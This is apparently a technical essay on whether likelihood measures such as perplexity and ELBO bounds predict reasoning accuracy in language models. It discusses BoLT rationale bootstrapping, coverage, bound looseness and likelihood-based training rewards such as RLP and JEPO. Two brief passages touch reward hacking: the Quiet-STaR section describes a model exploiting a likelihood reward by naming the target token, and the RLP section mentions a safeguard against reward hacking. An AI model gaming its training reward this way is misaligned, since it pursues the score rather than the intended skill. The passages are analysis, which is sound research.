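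The models with equal perplexity therefore differed in memory but not in reasoning. For models trained on the same text, this is evidence for the level claim on mathematics. However, the comparison uses average accuracy, and two models with the same average could still solve different problems.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that performed similarly with single attempts but differed clearly with repeated attempts. One was trained on 20 billion tokens with a complete schedule, in which the learning rate falls towards the end. The other was a snapshot taken after 20 billion tokens of a much longer run. Before fine-tuning, the first model scored 46.4% on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks and the snapshot scored 46.1%. After the same fine-tuning, the first model solved 2.8% of the easiest MATH problems with one attempt and the snapshot solved 2.5%. With 16 attempts,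 they solved 17.9% and 11.4% respectively.

The multiple-choice scores do not measure loss, and the snapshot's loss may have been clearly higher because its learning rate had not yet come down. At 40 billion tokens the snapshot was also behind on single attempts. Qi and colleagues do state that lower validation perplexity need not mean better generated answers, because further training after pretraining leaves models' probabilities poorly calibrated. They found that the scores a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the answers were a better guide, with correlations to accuracy of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most of the tasks.

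### When the lower perplexity picks the worse model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its training for 100 billion tokens with different objectives and data. They fine-tuned every version on common-sense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether a measure taken before fine-tuning predicted which one did better afterwards.

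| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | Retrieved documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on blanked-out spans | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot accuracy with retrieved documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Choosing the model with the lower next-token perplexity was right less than half the time, so choosing the one with the higher perplexity would have worked better. The error was also worst for the pairs that differed most after fine-tuning, where a useful measure should be most accurate.

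A likely reason is that the 50 versions had different training objectives. Some learned to predict the next token, some to fill in blanked-out spans, and some to do both. Models trained to fill in blanks tend to fine-tune well, but they have had less training in next-token prediction and probably score worse on it. The negative relationship may therefore come mostly from comparing models with different objectives.

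These percentages don't apply to the BoLT experiment because every model in it learned by next-token prediction. Zeng and colleagues also included no mathematics tasks. A related problem could still arise in BoLT, because measuring loss on plain pages puts models trained with rationales at a disadvantage.

### Could a model's own rationales narrow its coverage?

A model that trains on its own output can only learn from what it writes. If it rarely uses a valid way of solving a problem, that method could disappear over several rounds of training. BoLT draws only a few rationales per passage and selects among them by weight, and both choices affect this risk.

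Suppose the rationale generator writes one kind of rationale 1% of the time. With four samples per passage, that kind appears for only 3.9% of passages, which limits how much selection can favour it. The importance weights compare the model's posterior probability for a rationale with the generator's probability of writing it. If the posterior probability of this kind is 10%, its weight is high, and its share of the training data rises from 1% to about 3.1% in one round. If the posterior probability is 0.1%, its share drops to about 0.13%.

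Selection can broaden the range of rationales by keeping a rare kind that explains the passage well, or narrow it by removing a valid kind to which the model assigns low probability given the passage. For example, if a page solves a problem by algebra, a rationale that solves it by drawing a diagram would get low probability, even if the diagram would help with other problems. This is an inference from the algorithm, and it assumes that each new model reproduces the mix of rationales in its training data.

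Researchers have measured narrowing in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts and is rewarded for correct answers. When Qi and colleagues trained models for more than four passes over the problems, Pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, fell considerably. Accuracy with one attempt kept rising until somewhere between eight and 16 passes. The share of correct answers also kept growing on problems where at least one of 16 answers was correct. The models became more reliable on problems they could already solve but stopped solving some they had solved only occasionally.

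Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to the small number of attempts per update. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92.3% chance of containing no correct answer. Such a group provides almost no signal about that problem, while updates from easier problems continue to change the shared weights. A rare solution can therefore become rarer before training can reinforce it. In a test on 3,000 problems, Zhou found such losses among those the original model rarely solved.

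Bootstrapping on ordinary text differs from reinforcement learning in ways that could make narrowing milder. BoLT does not reward correct answers, every round includes the original human-written passages, and in the fixed-corpus experiment each round restarted from the same base model. STaR is closer to reinforcement learning because it filters rationales by their answers, although its hints bring back some of the hardest problems that the filter would otherwise remove.

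It is unclear from the BoLT results whether narrowing took place. Few-shot GSM8K accuracy fell over the rounds, but this is weak evidence of narrowing, which in reinforcement learning usually raises average accuracy while Pass@N falls. Narrowing would fit the fine-tuned GSM8K results somewhat better, because accuracy levelled off, and gains on some problems could have offset losses on others.

Ruan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question in that test, so the same samples are enough to calculate Pass@16 for every round. If Pass@16 fell between rounds two and four while average accuracy stayed level, the range of questions the models could solve had probably narrowed. If it rose, coverage was improving in a way that average accuracy didn't show.

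### Training on likelihood also improves coverage

Defenders of likelihood can find support in the same paper that introduced the coverage profile. Its main theorem is that maximizing the likelihood of the training data also produces good coverage, and does so faster than the KL divergence alone would suggest. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on coverage failure of roughly this form:

Cov_N ≲ (fine-grained error) / log N + (coarse error)

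Both errors shrink as the number of training examples grows, and the bound has no separate penalty for long responses. This is because of the logarithm. If a model makes a training response N times less likely than the true distribution does, its log-likelihood on that response is log N nats lower. A model that does this on many responses gives the training data too low a likelihood to be the maximum-likelihood model.

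This explains how a model can have a large KL divergence on long solutions and still find correct ones within a few attempts. It also makes next-token training a sensible way to get good coverage, even if its loss measures coverage poorly.

The theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type can match the data exactly and that training finds the likelihood maximum. The first assumption failed in practice in the graph experiment, because the model couldn't learn which rule applied. Chen and colleagues also construct a case with two candidate models, neither exactly right. The first is slightly wrong on most questions but has no coverage failures, while the second is exactly right on most questions and badly wrong on a few. Maximum likelihood picks the second at least a quarter of the time, however much data there is. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the whole range of mathematical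 web pages surely can't match its data exactly either.

In practice, training also stops short of maximum likelihood. For a simplified class of language models, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can produce coverage that worsens as responses get longer. Rescaling the gradients to limit their size removes this dependence on length. Coverage may therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the data, which would be another reason two models with similar losses could differ in coverage.

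### The difficulty of measuring coverage

A more practical objection is that researchers usually can't calculate the coverage profile, because it requires the probability of each response under the data, which is unknown for human-written text. The KL divergence also depends on this probability, but researchers can measure loss instead, which differs from the divergence only by a constant. Coverage has no such shortcut, because the unknown probability varies from one response to the next.

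Pass@N is the obvious substitute when answers can be checked, but it requires many samples per problem, while likelihood was attractive because it takes little compute. Pass@N can also overstate reasoning ability, since ten random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question include the right answer 94% of the time.

The coverage profile can also be too strict for reasoning, because it applies to the full response. A model that reaches the right answer by a different route, or in different words, counts as failing to cover the original solution. Chen and colleagues suggest a version that compares only the probabilities of the final answer. This version is closer to what benchmarks test, but it again requires the sum over all possible rationales that makes log p(x) hard to compute.

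The profile can be calculated when the training responses come from a model whose probabilities are available. Bootstrapping nearly meets this condition, since each round's rationales come from the previous round's model. Researchers could take a set of round-one rationales and count how many are at least 100 times less likely under the round-four model. The raw count would be hard to interpret because some rationales should become much less likely, such as the round-one rationale for the dryer problem, which arrived at the wrong price. The count would be informative only for rationales that had been checked and found correct. A loss of coverage on those would be a clear sign of harm even if the average likelihood had improved.

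## Whether a better lower bound means a better model

When rationales are hidden, researchers usually can't measure average loss, though arguments about it assume they can. The main likelihood curve in the BoLT experiment is therefore a lower bound. This bound can rise even if the model predicts text no better than before, because a better rationale generator also raises it by narrowing the posterior gap.

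### Two ways for the bound to rise

Between one round and the next, for any passage,

change in ELBO = change in log-likelihood − change in posterior gap

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, and in an early round its log-likelihood is −100 nats and the gap is 12 nats. The table shows three things that could happen by a later round.

| | Log-likelihood | Posterior gap | ELBO | ELBO per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
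| Early round | −100 | 12 | −112 | −0.56 |
| Generator improves, model doesn't | −100 | 6 | −106 | −0.53 |
| Model improves, gap stays the same | −94 | 12 | −106 | −0.53 |
| Model improves, generator falls behind | −94 | 18 | −112 | −0.56 |

A better generator and a better model each raise the bound by 0.03 nats per token, so the bound alone can't show which of them improved. The bound can also stay flat while the model improves.

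In BoLT, the same network is both model and generator, and each round trains it in both roles on the same pairs of passages and rationales. If training worked perfectly, the model's joint distribution p(z, x) would match those pairs, the generator would match their distribution of rationales given passages, and the gap would be zero, even if the rationales were useless. A shrinking gap therefore shows that the network's two roles are more consistent with each other, but not that it reasons better.

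### What a smaller gap does for the next round

The gap still matters because the generator writes the next round's training data. If the generator in the two-rationale example learned to match the posterior, the bound would rise from −2.07 to −1.97, and the helpful rationale's share of the generator's output would rise from 50% to 71%. The model's log-likelihood would not change yet, but the next model would train on better rationales.

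Tightening the bound only helps if the posterior gives high probability to good reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's false explanation of the swirling water could make the reader's comment easy to predict, so a model's posterior might well give it high probability. Tightening the bound would then put more false explanations into the training data.

A smaller gap also makes BoLT's selection step less useful. When the generator matches the posterior exactly, every rationale has the same importance weight, p(x), so resampling picks among them at random. Any further improvement must then come from training on the rationales.

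### Bounds with different K or different generators

Drawing more samples raises the bound without changing the model or the generator. If the logarithms of the importance weights are normally distributed, a gap of 12 nats implies a standard deviation of about 4.9 nats. Scoring with four rationales instead of one then reduces the gap to about 8 nats, and scoring with 16 reduces it to about 6. Going from K = 1 to K = 16 between two measurements would produce the same gain of 0.03 nats per token as in the table above.

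Burda and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared models of handwritten digits trained with different values of K. They scored every model with the same 5,000-sample bound, so the number of samples used for scoring can't explain differences in their scores. Their two-layer model had a loss of 82.90 nats per image when trained with K = 50 and 85.33 when trained with K = 1.

Ruan and colleagues also score every model with the same number of rationales, even when they vary the number sampled for training. But each round's model generates the rationales used to score it, so the bounds for different rounds still come from different generators.

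A tighter bound doesn't always improve training either. According to *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (2018), using more samples to tighten the bound usually helps train the main model but weakens the generator's training signal relative to its noise. That result concerns generators trained by following the gradient of the bound. BoLT's generator learns by imitating selected rationales, so it may not have this problem.

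### How much a bound can distort a comparison

Researchers have measured examples of this in diffusion language models, which generate text over many steps by filling in masked tokens or correcting random ones, instead of writing from left to right. Their likelihood also involves a hidden variable, which for masked models is the order in which they reveal tokens. Researchers normally report a lower bound on this likelihood that averages over random orders.

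In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) calculated exact likelihoods for existing masked models by fixing the rule that picks the next position. On one held-out corpus, the perplexity of the model SEDD was 32.68 under the bound and 31.51 when calculated exactly, while that of the model MDLM was 31.78 and 29.03. The models stayed in the same order, but the difference between them grew from 0.90 to 2.48 points. The estimated compute that masked models need to match ordinary left-to-right models fell from 16 times as much to nine times.

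The choice of score also changed accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where the option with the highest likelihood counts as the model's answer. An 8-billion-parameter model did better on all six tasks with the exact score than with the bound, by up to 9.7 percentage points. Not all of this gain comes from looseness in the bound, because the exact score also assumes a different order, such as revealing the most confident predictions first. That order may be better than a random one.

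Different kinds of diffusion model are even harder to compare. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds with 1.7 billion parameters, along with a left-to-right model. The diffusion model that corrects random tokens had worse validation perplexity than the masked and left-to-right models, but it scored highest on GSM8K after fine-tuning. We can't tell from these scores whether its bound was looser, its ability to revise tokens helped it solve problems, or likelihood is a poor guide here.

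Sahoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead across families. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise found that benchmark performance generally followed the ELBO, although models that correct random tokens did slightly better on reasoning-heavy tasks than on knowledge-heavy ones.

By this standard, comparing BoLT's rounds with one another is fairly safe, because they share an architecture, a training method and a way of computing the bound. It is much riskier to compare a BoLT model's bound with the exact likelihood of a model trained on raw pages.

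### A good bound with an unused rationale

Even an exact likelihood would not show whether the rationales help. The ELBO has two parts, the loss on the text after a rationale and the penalty for rationales the model would be unlikely to write unprompted. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call these the distortion and the rate:

ELBO = −(distortion + rate)

Many combinations of the two add up to the same bound. Alemi and colleagues trained one architecture on images of handwritten digits several times, changing how heavily training penalized the rate. Two of the resulting models had almost the same ELBO:

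| | Rate | Distortion | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 |
| Penalty weight 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 |

The model with a rate near zero did not use its hidden variable. When given an image of an 8 to reconstruct, it produced a 3. The other model's hidden variable preserved the digit's identity and stroke thickness. On a set of handwritten characters, 14 models with ELBOs within one nat of the best had rates from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

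They also built artificial data in which a hidden cause carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. Ordinary ELBO training reproduced the data almost perfectly, but with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model with a target rate of 0.5, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the hidden cause, while fitting the data equally well. Results were similar across dozens of random starting points.

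This tends to happen when a model is powerful enough to predict the data without the hidden variable, as language models are, because they can predict each token from the ones before it. For example, two models could both have an ELBO of −106 on the 200-token passage. One might ignore its rationales and have a rate of 0 and a distortion of 106. The other might have a rate of 30 and a distortion of 76, which means its rationales make the passage about ten trillion times more likely.

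A high rate doesn't prove that the rationales help either, because the rate is only an upper limit on how much information they carry about the passage. Even if the generator fills its rationales with details from the passage, the model may still predict the passage from the earlier text alone.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, found the same problem in pretrained language models on reasoning tasks. They wanted a hidden vector to determine a model's strategy, such as which algorithm it uses to sort a list. The pretrained model could already produce its usual mix of solutions without the vector, so it could maximize the ELBO while ignoring the vector. During training, the models kept producing valid solutions, but the vector carried less and less information and bore little relation to the strategy. The original model did encode the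 strategy, since a simple classifier could read it from the model's internal activations.

They got better results by making the vector account mainly for tokens that the original model predicted poorly, which are often where strategies diverge. However, all their tasks were artificial, and their hidden variable was a vector rather than text.

BoLT is less likely to end up with empty rationales because it starts from detailed ones generated by GPT-4o-mini and keeps training the model to write them. The model could still learn to write fluent rationales but ignore them when predicting the passage. If it did, p(x | z) would be the same for every rationale, so the importance weights would depend only on p(z) / q(z | x). Selection would then favour generic rationales that fit almost any passage.

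When Ruan and colleagues stopped a model from using the rationale format, its GSM8K accuracy dropped, which is some evidence against this. But that model had trained on GPT-4o-mini's rationales, so the drop shows that a model can learn to use good rationales, not that the bootstrapped models made more use of their own with each round.

### Plain likelihood as a cross-check

The NLL of plain pages offers a partial check, because computing it requires no rationales, generator or importance weights. Ruan and colleagues describe plain pages as out of distribution for their models, but the NLL followed the same trend as the bound in both set-ups.

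Plain pages may differ less from these models' training data than that description suggests. About half the rationales in training come after their passages, so if the loss covers every token, as in standard next-token training, the model is often trained to predict a passage before seeing its rationale. However, the context still contains earlier rationales, which a plain page lacks.

Because the two measures agree, it is very unlikely that only the generator improved. A better match between generator and posterior can't lower a page's NLL when it is computed without rationales, so the network must also have become better at predicting mathematical text directly.

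Plain NLL doesn't show how much of the bound's improvement came from the model. Suppose the bound rose by 0.03 nats per token and plain NLL fell by 0.01. The remaining 0.02 can't be attributed to the generator, because plain NLL measures how well the network predicts without rationales, while the bound is on the likelihood summed over all rationales. Prediction with rationales could have improved by more or less than 0.01.

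Plain NLL could also fall for reasons unrelated to reasoning. If later rationales read more like ordinary mathematical web pages, training on them would make the model better at predicting plain pages. A lower NLL also doesn't mean that the rationales help, since a model could get better at predicting plain text without using them.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

Researchers could answer most of these questions with the saved models from each round. The easiest step is to follow Alemi and colleagues' advice and report rate and distortion separately. This takes no extra runs of the model, because BoLT already computes p(z), p(x | z) and q(z | x) for its importance weights. If distortion fell from round to round while the rate stayed level, the bound would have improved because the model predicted passages better from their rationales.

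Scoring every round with many more samples would show how much of the gain came from a smaller gap. In the example where the gap shrinks from 12 nats to 6 but the model doesn't change, the bound appears to gain 6 nats with one sample. If the log weights follow a bell curve, that gain drops to about 4.6 nats with four samples and below 2 with 5,000. The gain would suggest a better model if it settled at a positive value as the number of samples grew, but would come mostly from the generator if it kept shrinking.

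Large-K estimates are unlikely to be much too high. Burda and colleagues show that the chance of overestimating the log-likelihood by more than b nats is at most e^−b, or 5% for 3 nats. But the estimates can be far too low if the generator never writes some of the rationales that matter. In the two-rationale example, a generator that always wrote the unhelpful one would give an estimate of −3.22 instead of −1.97, however many samples it drew. The weights would all be equal, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Drawing rationales from several rounds' generators would reduce this risk.

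To isolate the generator's contribution, researchers could score the round-one model on rationales from the round-four generator, using that generator's probabilities in the importance weights. The round-one model's log-likelihood is fixed, so any rise in its bound must come from a smaller gap between the two. Scoring the round-four model on the same rationales would then show the effect of changing the model. Part of that effect could come from the model's posterior moving closer to the generator, so this comparison would also need a large-K estimate. The frozen-generator runs by Ruan and colleagues test whether better rationales produce better models, but they don't separate changes in log-likelihood from changes in the gap.

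Researchers could test whether the model uses its rationales by measuring p(x | z) with the passage's own rationale, with one from a different passage, and with a blank of the same length. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) includes a similar test of small models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. Across ten models, removing the vectors lowered accuracy on a logic benchmark by only 0.2 to 6.5 percentage points, so the vectors contributed little to most of the models' accuracy.

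Tests that replace a rationale with a blank or with one from another passage can mislead. A blank may hurt predictions just because it is unlike anything in training, and a rationale about a different subject may hurt them through its misleading content. Swapping rationales between passages on the same topic would be fairer, because the replacement would have the right vocabulary but the wrong reasoning. A rationale that copied the passage would still pass all these tests, so researchers would also need to check that the rate had not risen.

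They could run the same swaps on MATH and GSM8K questions by giving the model a rationale written for a similar problem with different numbers. If swaps lowered both likelihood and accuracy more in round four than in round one, the model would have come to depend more on the content of its rationales. If only the drop in likelihood grew, the rationales would be helping the model predict mathematical text without helping it solve problems.

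## What happens when likelihood becomes the training reward

The BoLT experiment used likelihood to help choose rationales, but then trained the model by ordinary next-token prediction. Other methods directly reward a model for writing rationales that make text more likely. Training then reinforces whatever raises likelihood, whether or not it involves sound reasoning. If accuracy still improves, that is better evidence of a link than a correlation across finished models, because the researchers deliberately changed likelihood and then measured accuracy.

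### From Quiet-STaR to a correct next token

Quiet-STaR used likelihood as a training reward in 2024, reinforcing short rationales that made the next few words more likely. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can exploit this reward by putting the target token in its rationale, though they don't report how often this happens.

The model writes its rationale before seeing the token it must predict, so it can only name that token by guessing. A rationale that names a likely word and makes the model almost certain of it can lower the average reward, because overconfidence raises the expected loss. Naming a guess raises the average reward only if the model has memorized the text or had given the word too low a probability.

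Dong and colleagues' own method, reinforcement pre-training, rewards correct predictions instead of likelihood. The model reasons at length, then predicts what comes next, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, on 4,428 competition problems with solutions. A smaller model selected the tokens that were hard to predict, and the main model made eight attempts at each.

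On held-out solutions, the original model predicted 41.6% of the easiest group of these tokens correctly without reasoning, and the trained model predicted 45.1% with reasoning. When both models reasoned before answering, benchmark accuracy also rose, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. On 200 problems from another collection, the score rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, although a gain that size on so few problems could be partly luck.

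Dong and colleagues also gave the original model ordinary next-token training on the same competition solutions. Its score on the 200 problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, perhaps because it stopped reasoning at length. This training maximizes the likelihood of mathematical solutions, so it presumably lowered the model's loss on similar text even as its accuracy fell. But the paper reports next-token accuracy instead of likelihood, so its results can't confirm the lower loss.

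### The reward in RLP

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward likelihood itself. Their model writes a rationale before a token, and the reward is the amount by which the rationale improves the prediction:

reward = log p(token | context, rationale) − log p̄(token | context)

Here p̄ is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes from the context without a rationale. After each training step, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the model's current weights.

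For example, suppose the next token is "Celsius" and the copy gives it a probability of 0.5. A rationale that raises the probability to 0.8 gets a reward of log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47, while one that lowers it to 0.4 gets −0.22. The method needs no answer key, so it can train on any text.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that for any fixed context and rationale, the expected reward is a difference between two cross-entropies:

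expected reward = cross-entropy of the copy without the rationale − cross-entropy of the model with it

Cross-entropy is the average loss, −log p, when the next token is drawn from the data's true distribution. The proof averages each logarithm in the reward over the possible next tokens, which turns −log p into the cross-entropy.

Suppose "Celsius" comes next 70% of the time and "Fahrenheit" 30%, and the copy gives each a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 0.69. A rationale that moves the model to the correct 70/30 split lowers the cross-entropy to 0.61, so its average reward is 0.08. A rationale that makes the model 99% sure of "Celsius" raises the cross-entropy to 1.39, so its average reward is −0.70. Rationales that improve the whole distribution therefore get a higher reward than those that only increase confidence.

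The result also fits the lower bounds described earlier. RLP's model writes rationales without seeing the token, so the generator q(z | x) is p(z) and the divergence term in the ELBO is zero. This leaves the average of log p(x | z), which can't exceed log p(x). A higher reward against a fixed copy of the model therefore means a higher lower bound on the token's likelihood averaged over all the rationales the model might have written.

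None of this guarantees better reasoning on a test. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward only one randomly chosen token in each document, to save compute. Most of these tokens are ordinary words, and few are decisive steps in a calculation. They hope that a model that learns to think usefully before ordinary words will also think usefully about problems.

### Why the slow-moving copy makes no difference

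For each chosen token, the model writes 16 rationales. Training compares each rationale's reward with the group average, then makes rationales above the average more likely and those below it less likely. It doesn't directly adjust the prediction of the token.

The copy's prediction is the same for all 16 rationales, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group average. In the algorithm as published, the copy changes the size of the reward but has no effect on what the model learns. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit it with helping to prevent reward hacking, but when they tested four update speeds for the copy, overall accuracy ranged only from 38.8% to 39.5%. Unless their code differs from the published algorithm, this range reflects chance variation between runs, and similarly small differences in their other tests mean little.

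A rationale therefore also only has to score higher than the others in its group. In a worked example from the paper, four rationales receive rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so all of them make the prediction worse than the copy's. Training still makes the last one more common. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that this raises the average reward, and they expect such rationales to become helpful in time. But early in training, the model can learn to write reasoning that is worse than no reasoning.

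### Accuracy after RLP training

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One version trained with RLP on a billion tokens of academic papers, textbooks and web pages, and another on the same tokens with ordinary next-token prediction (continued pretraining).

| Benchmark | Original model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.16% | 72.85% | 74.48% |
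| MATH (500 problems) | 48.45% | 57.52% | 58.48% |
| AMC23, competition problems | 25.94% | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| MMLU | 50.08% | 41.95% | 56.14% |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.17% | 27.81% | 34.62% |
| Overall average | 30.32% | 30.85% | 36.03% |
| Overall average after further training | 39.34% | 39.90% | 42.51% |

The published mathematics averages are slightly too low because each is the sum of five scores divided by six. Correcting this raises the overall averages to about 31.9%, 32.9% and 38.1%, and leaves the gaps almost unchanged.

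The gap between RLP and continued pretraining comes mostly from science and general knowledge. On the five mathematics benchmarks, RLP's corrected average is only 1.2 points higher. RLP improved both mathematics and MMLU scores, while continued pretraining also raised mathematics scores a great deal but cut MMLU from 50.08% to 41.95%. The overall average widens the gap between the two methods because it counts science twice, once with the model's most likely answers and once with sampled ones.

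The comparison may also put continued pretraining at a disadvantage. Based on the batch sizes that Hatamizadeh and colleagues list, continued pretraining updated the model's weights roughly 170 times, compared with about 1,200 for RLP, and its learning rate was no higher. They partly address this with a second comparison on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning-heavy text, in which they gave continued pretraining about 35 times as many tokens to match RLP's total compute. RLP still averaged 43.4% against 38.0%, and led by almost six points on mathematics.

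Rewarding likelihood also worked better than rewarding a correct guess. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the same model with each method, using the same text and the same number of rewarded tokens. The model averaged 35.7% with reinforcement pre-training, which rewards correct guesses, and 42.9% with RLP. RLP helped even when the text contained little explicit reasoning. After 200 steps on general web pages, the average rose from 34.2% to 42.1%.

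These are some of the best results for the view that accuracy follows likelihood, but accuracy could also be very poor with the same reward. Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied the maximum length of a rationale and found that GSM8K accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.1% with a limit of 2,048 tokens but fell to 2.8% with a limit of 64. The short limit may have cut off the model's answers during the test, or it may have taught the model to stop reasoning too early, in which case training for likelihood destroyed nearly all its ability to solve word problems.

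The largest gains came from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a copy from near the end of pretraining and trained it with RLP on 250 million tokens. It averaged 61.32% overall, compared with 42.81% for the version that finished ordinary pretraining. It scored higher on GSM8K (85.98% versus 72.31%) and MMLU (78.76% versus 54.12%), but lower on AMC23 (57.19% versus 70.63%) and slightly lower on MATH. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the difference there is about five problems.

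RLP probably taught the model to use what it already knew when answering questions, because a model that has seen almost 20 trillion tokens can't learn 25 points' worth of general knowledge from 250 million more. The results after further training support this. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on MATH problems. They describe the gains as compounding because the final scores are higher than before, but RLP's lead shrank. On the 12-billion-parameter model it fell from 18.5 points to 2.8, and on the smaller model its lead over continued pretraining halved, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

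### Whether RLP improved held-out likelihood

Hatamizadeh and colleagues discuss the change in held-out likelihood only briefly, in an appendix. RLP lowered the smaller model's NLL from 1.06 to 0.86 nats per token on Nemotron-CrossThink and from 1.77 to 1.50 on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Likelihood and average accuracy therefore improved together, as the sign claim predicts.

The comparison omits the model with continued pretraining, which would best test the level claim. That model scored five points worse than the RLP model on average, but it may have reached a lower loss, because continued pretraining minimizes next-token loss directly. If the RLP model also had the lower loss, that would be strong evidence that likelihood is a good guide to reasoning.

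It is also unclear what the figures measure. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained on CrossThink in several experiments and don't say whether they kept the scored documents out of training. They credit the improvement to the model's thoughts, which suggests that the model wrote rationales before predicting, but they describe the measure as perplexity on ordinary tokens. If the model was scored without rationales, the result would mean that RLP also improved direct prediction, which it never trained the model to do.

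### Rewards with and without the logarithm

Kwiatkowski and colleagues report both likelihood and accuracy for several rewards. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on mathematics problems with short answers. Each model writes a rationale and then an answer. The simplest reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The second, from the VeriFree method, is the probability the model gives the reference answer after writing its rationale. On average this equals the right-or-wrong reward, but it varies less because the model doesn't have to sample an answer. The third is the logarithm of that probability.

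They also fine-tuned models to give the answer directly, with no rationale. The table shows results for Llama on MATH and for Qwen on DeepScaleR, a larger set of math problems. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity is measured on the reference answers.

| Training | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, perplexity | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, perplexity |
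|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 14.0% | 11.0% | 13.1 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning, no rationale | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 11.5% | 6.5% | 2.1 |

With greedy decoding, all three rewards worked about equally well. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, models trained with the log-probability reward scored between 0.4 points below and 3.9 points above those trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Each result averages only two training runs, so most of these differences are probably too small to matter. Maximizing likelihood was enough to produce good accuracy on these problems.

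However, good accuracy did not require good likelihood. Right-or-wrong training raised Qwen's greedy accuracy on DeepScaleR from 14.0% to 38.3%, while its perplexity worsened from 13.1 to 34.9. The version fine-tuned without rationales had a much better perplexity of 2.1 but solved only 11.5% of the problems.

The level claim clearly fails here, and measuring likelihood on the wrong text can't be the reason, because these are the reference answers to the test problems. Some of the gap arises because Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimate perplexity from a single rationale per question, which makes the models that write rationales look worse than they are. But with 32 rationales, the average log-probability per token was still −2.38 for right-or-wrong training, compared with −0.56 for the log-probability reward and −0.76 for fine-tuning without rationales.

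The logarithm changes which questions matter most in training. Suppose a better rationale raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.01 on a very hard question, and from 0.5 to 0.9 on an easier one. The probability reward rises by 0.009 on the hard question and 0.4 on the easier one, while the log-probability reward rises by 2.3 on the hard question and 0.59 on the easier one. The logarithm therefore puts much more weight on questions that the model almost always gets wrong. It also strongly penalizes confident mistakes, whereas the plain probability reward falls by only 0.01 when the probability of the right answer drops from 0.01 to zero.

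When the models sampled their answers, the log-probability reward did much worse than right-or-wrong training, with accuracy 6.7 to 12.8 points lower in all four combinations. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that this reward leaves some probability on every plausible answer, which makes the model less likely to be confidently wrong but more likely to pick a wrong answer at random. Spreading probability might improve coverage when the model gets many attempts, but their metrics don't include Pass@N.

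They also tested JEPO, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025. JEPO samples several rationales for a question, averages the model's probability of the right answer given each one, and takes the logarithm of that average. This is the K-sample bound from the first section, with rationales that the model writes without seeing the answer.

Suppose one rationale leads to the right answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.01. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is −2.36, while the logarithm of their average is −0.79. For two mediocre rationales that each lead to the right answer with probability 0.2, both values are −1.61. The first pair gets the right answer more than twice as often, and JEPO ranks it higher, but the plain log-probability reward ranks the mediocre pair higher.

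The results fit this example. With four rationales per question, training on JEPO's tighter bound gave sampled accuracy 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than training on the plain log-probability reward. Greedy accuracy was not clearly different, and likelihood over 32 rationales was about the same or slightly worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider JEPO's extra complexity unjustified in their experiments because they found no strong difference in greedy accuracy.

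### When the rationales disappear

Likelihood rewards are most attractive for long answers, such as proofs, which a program can't easily mark as right or wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on theorem proofs and on general instructions with long responses. These are their results for Llama on the proofs:

| Training | Perplexity of the reference proof | Average rationale length |
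|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 tokens |
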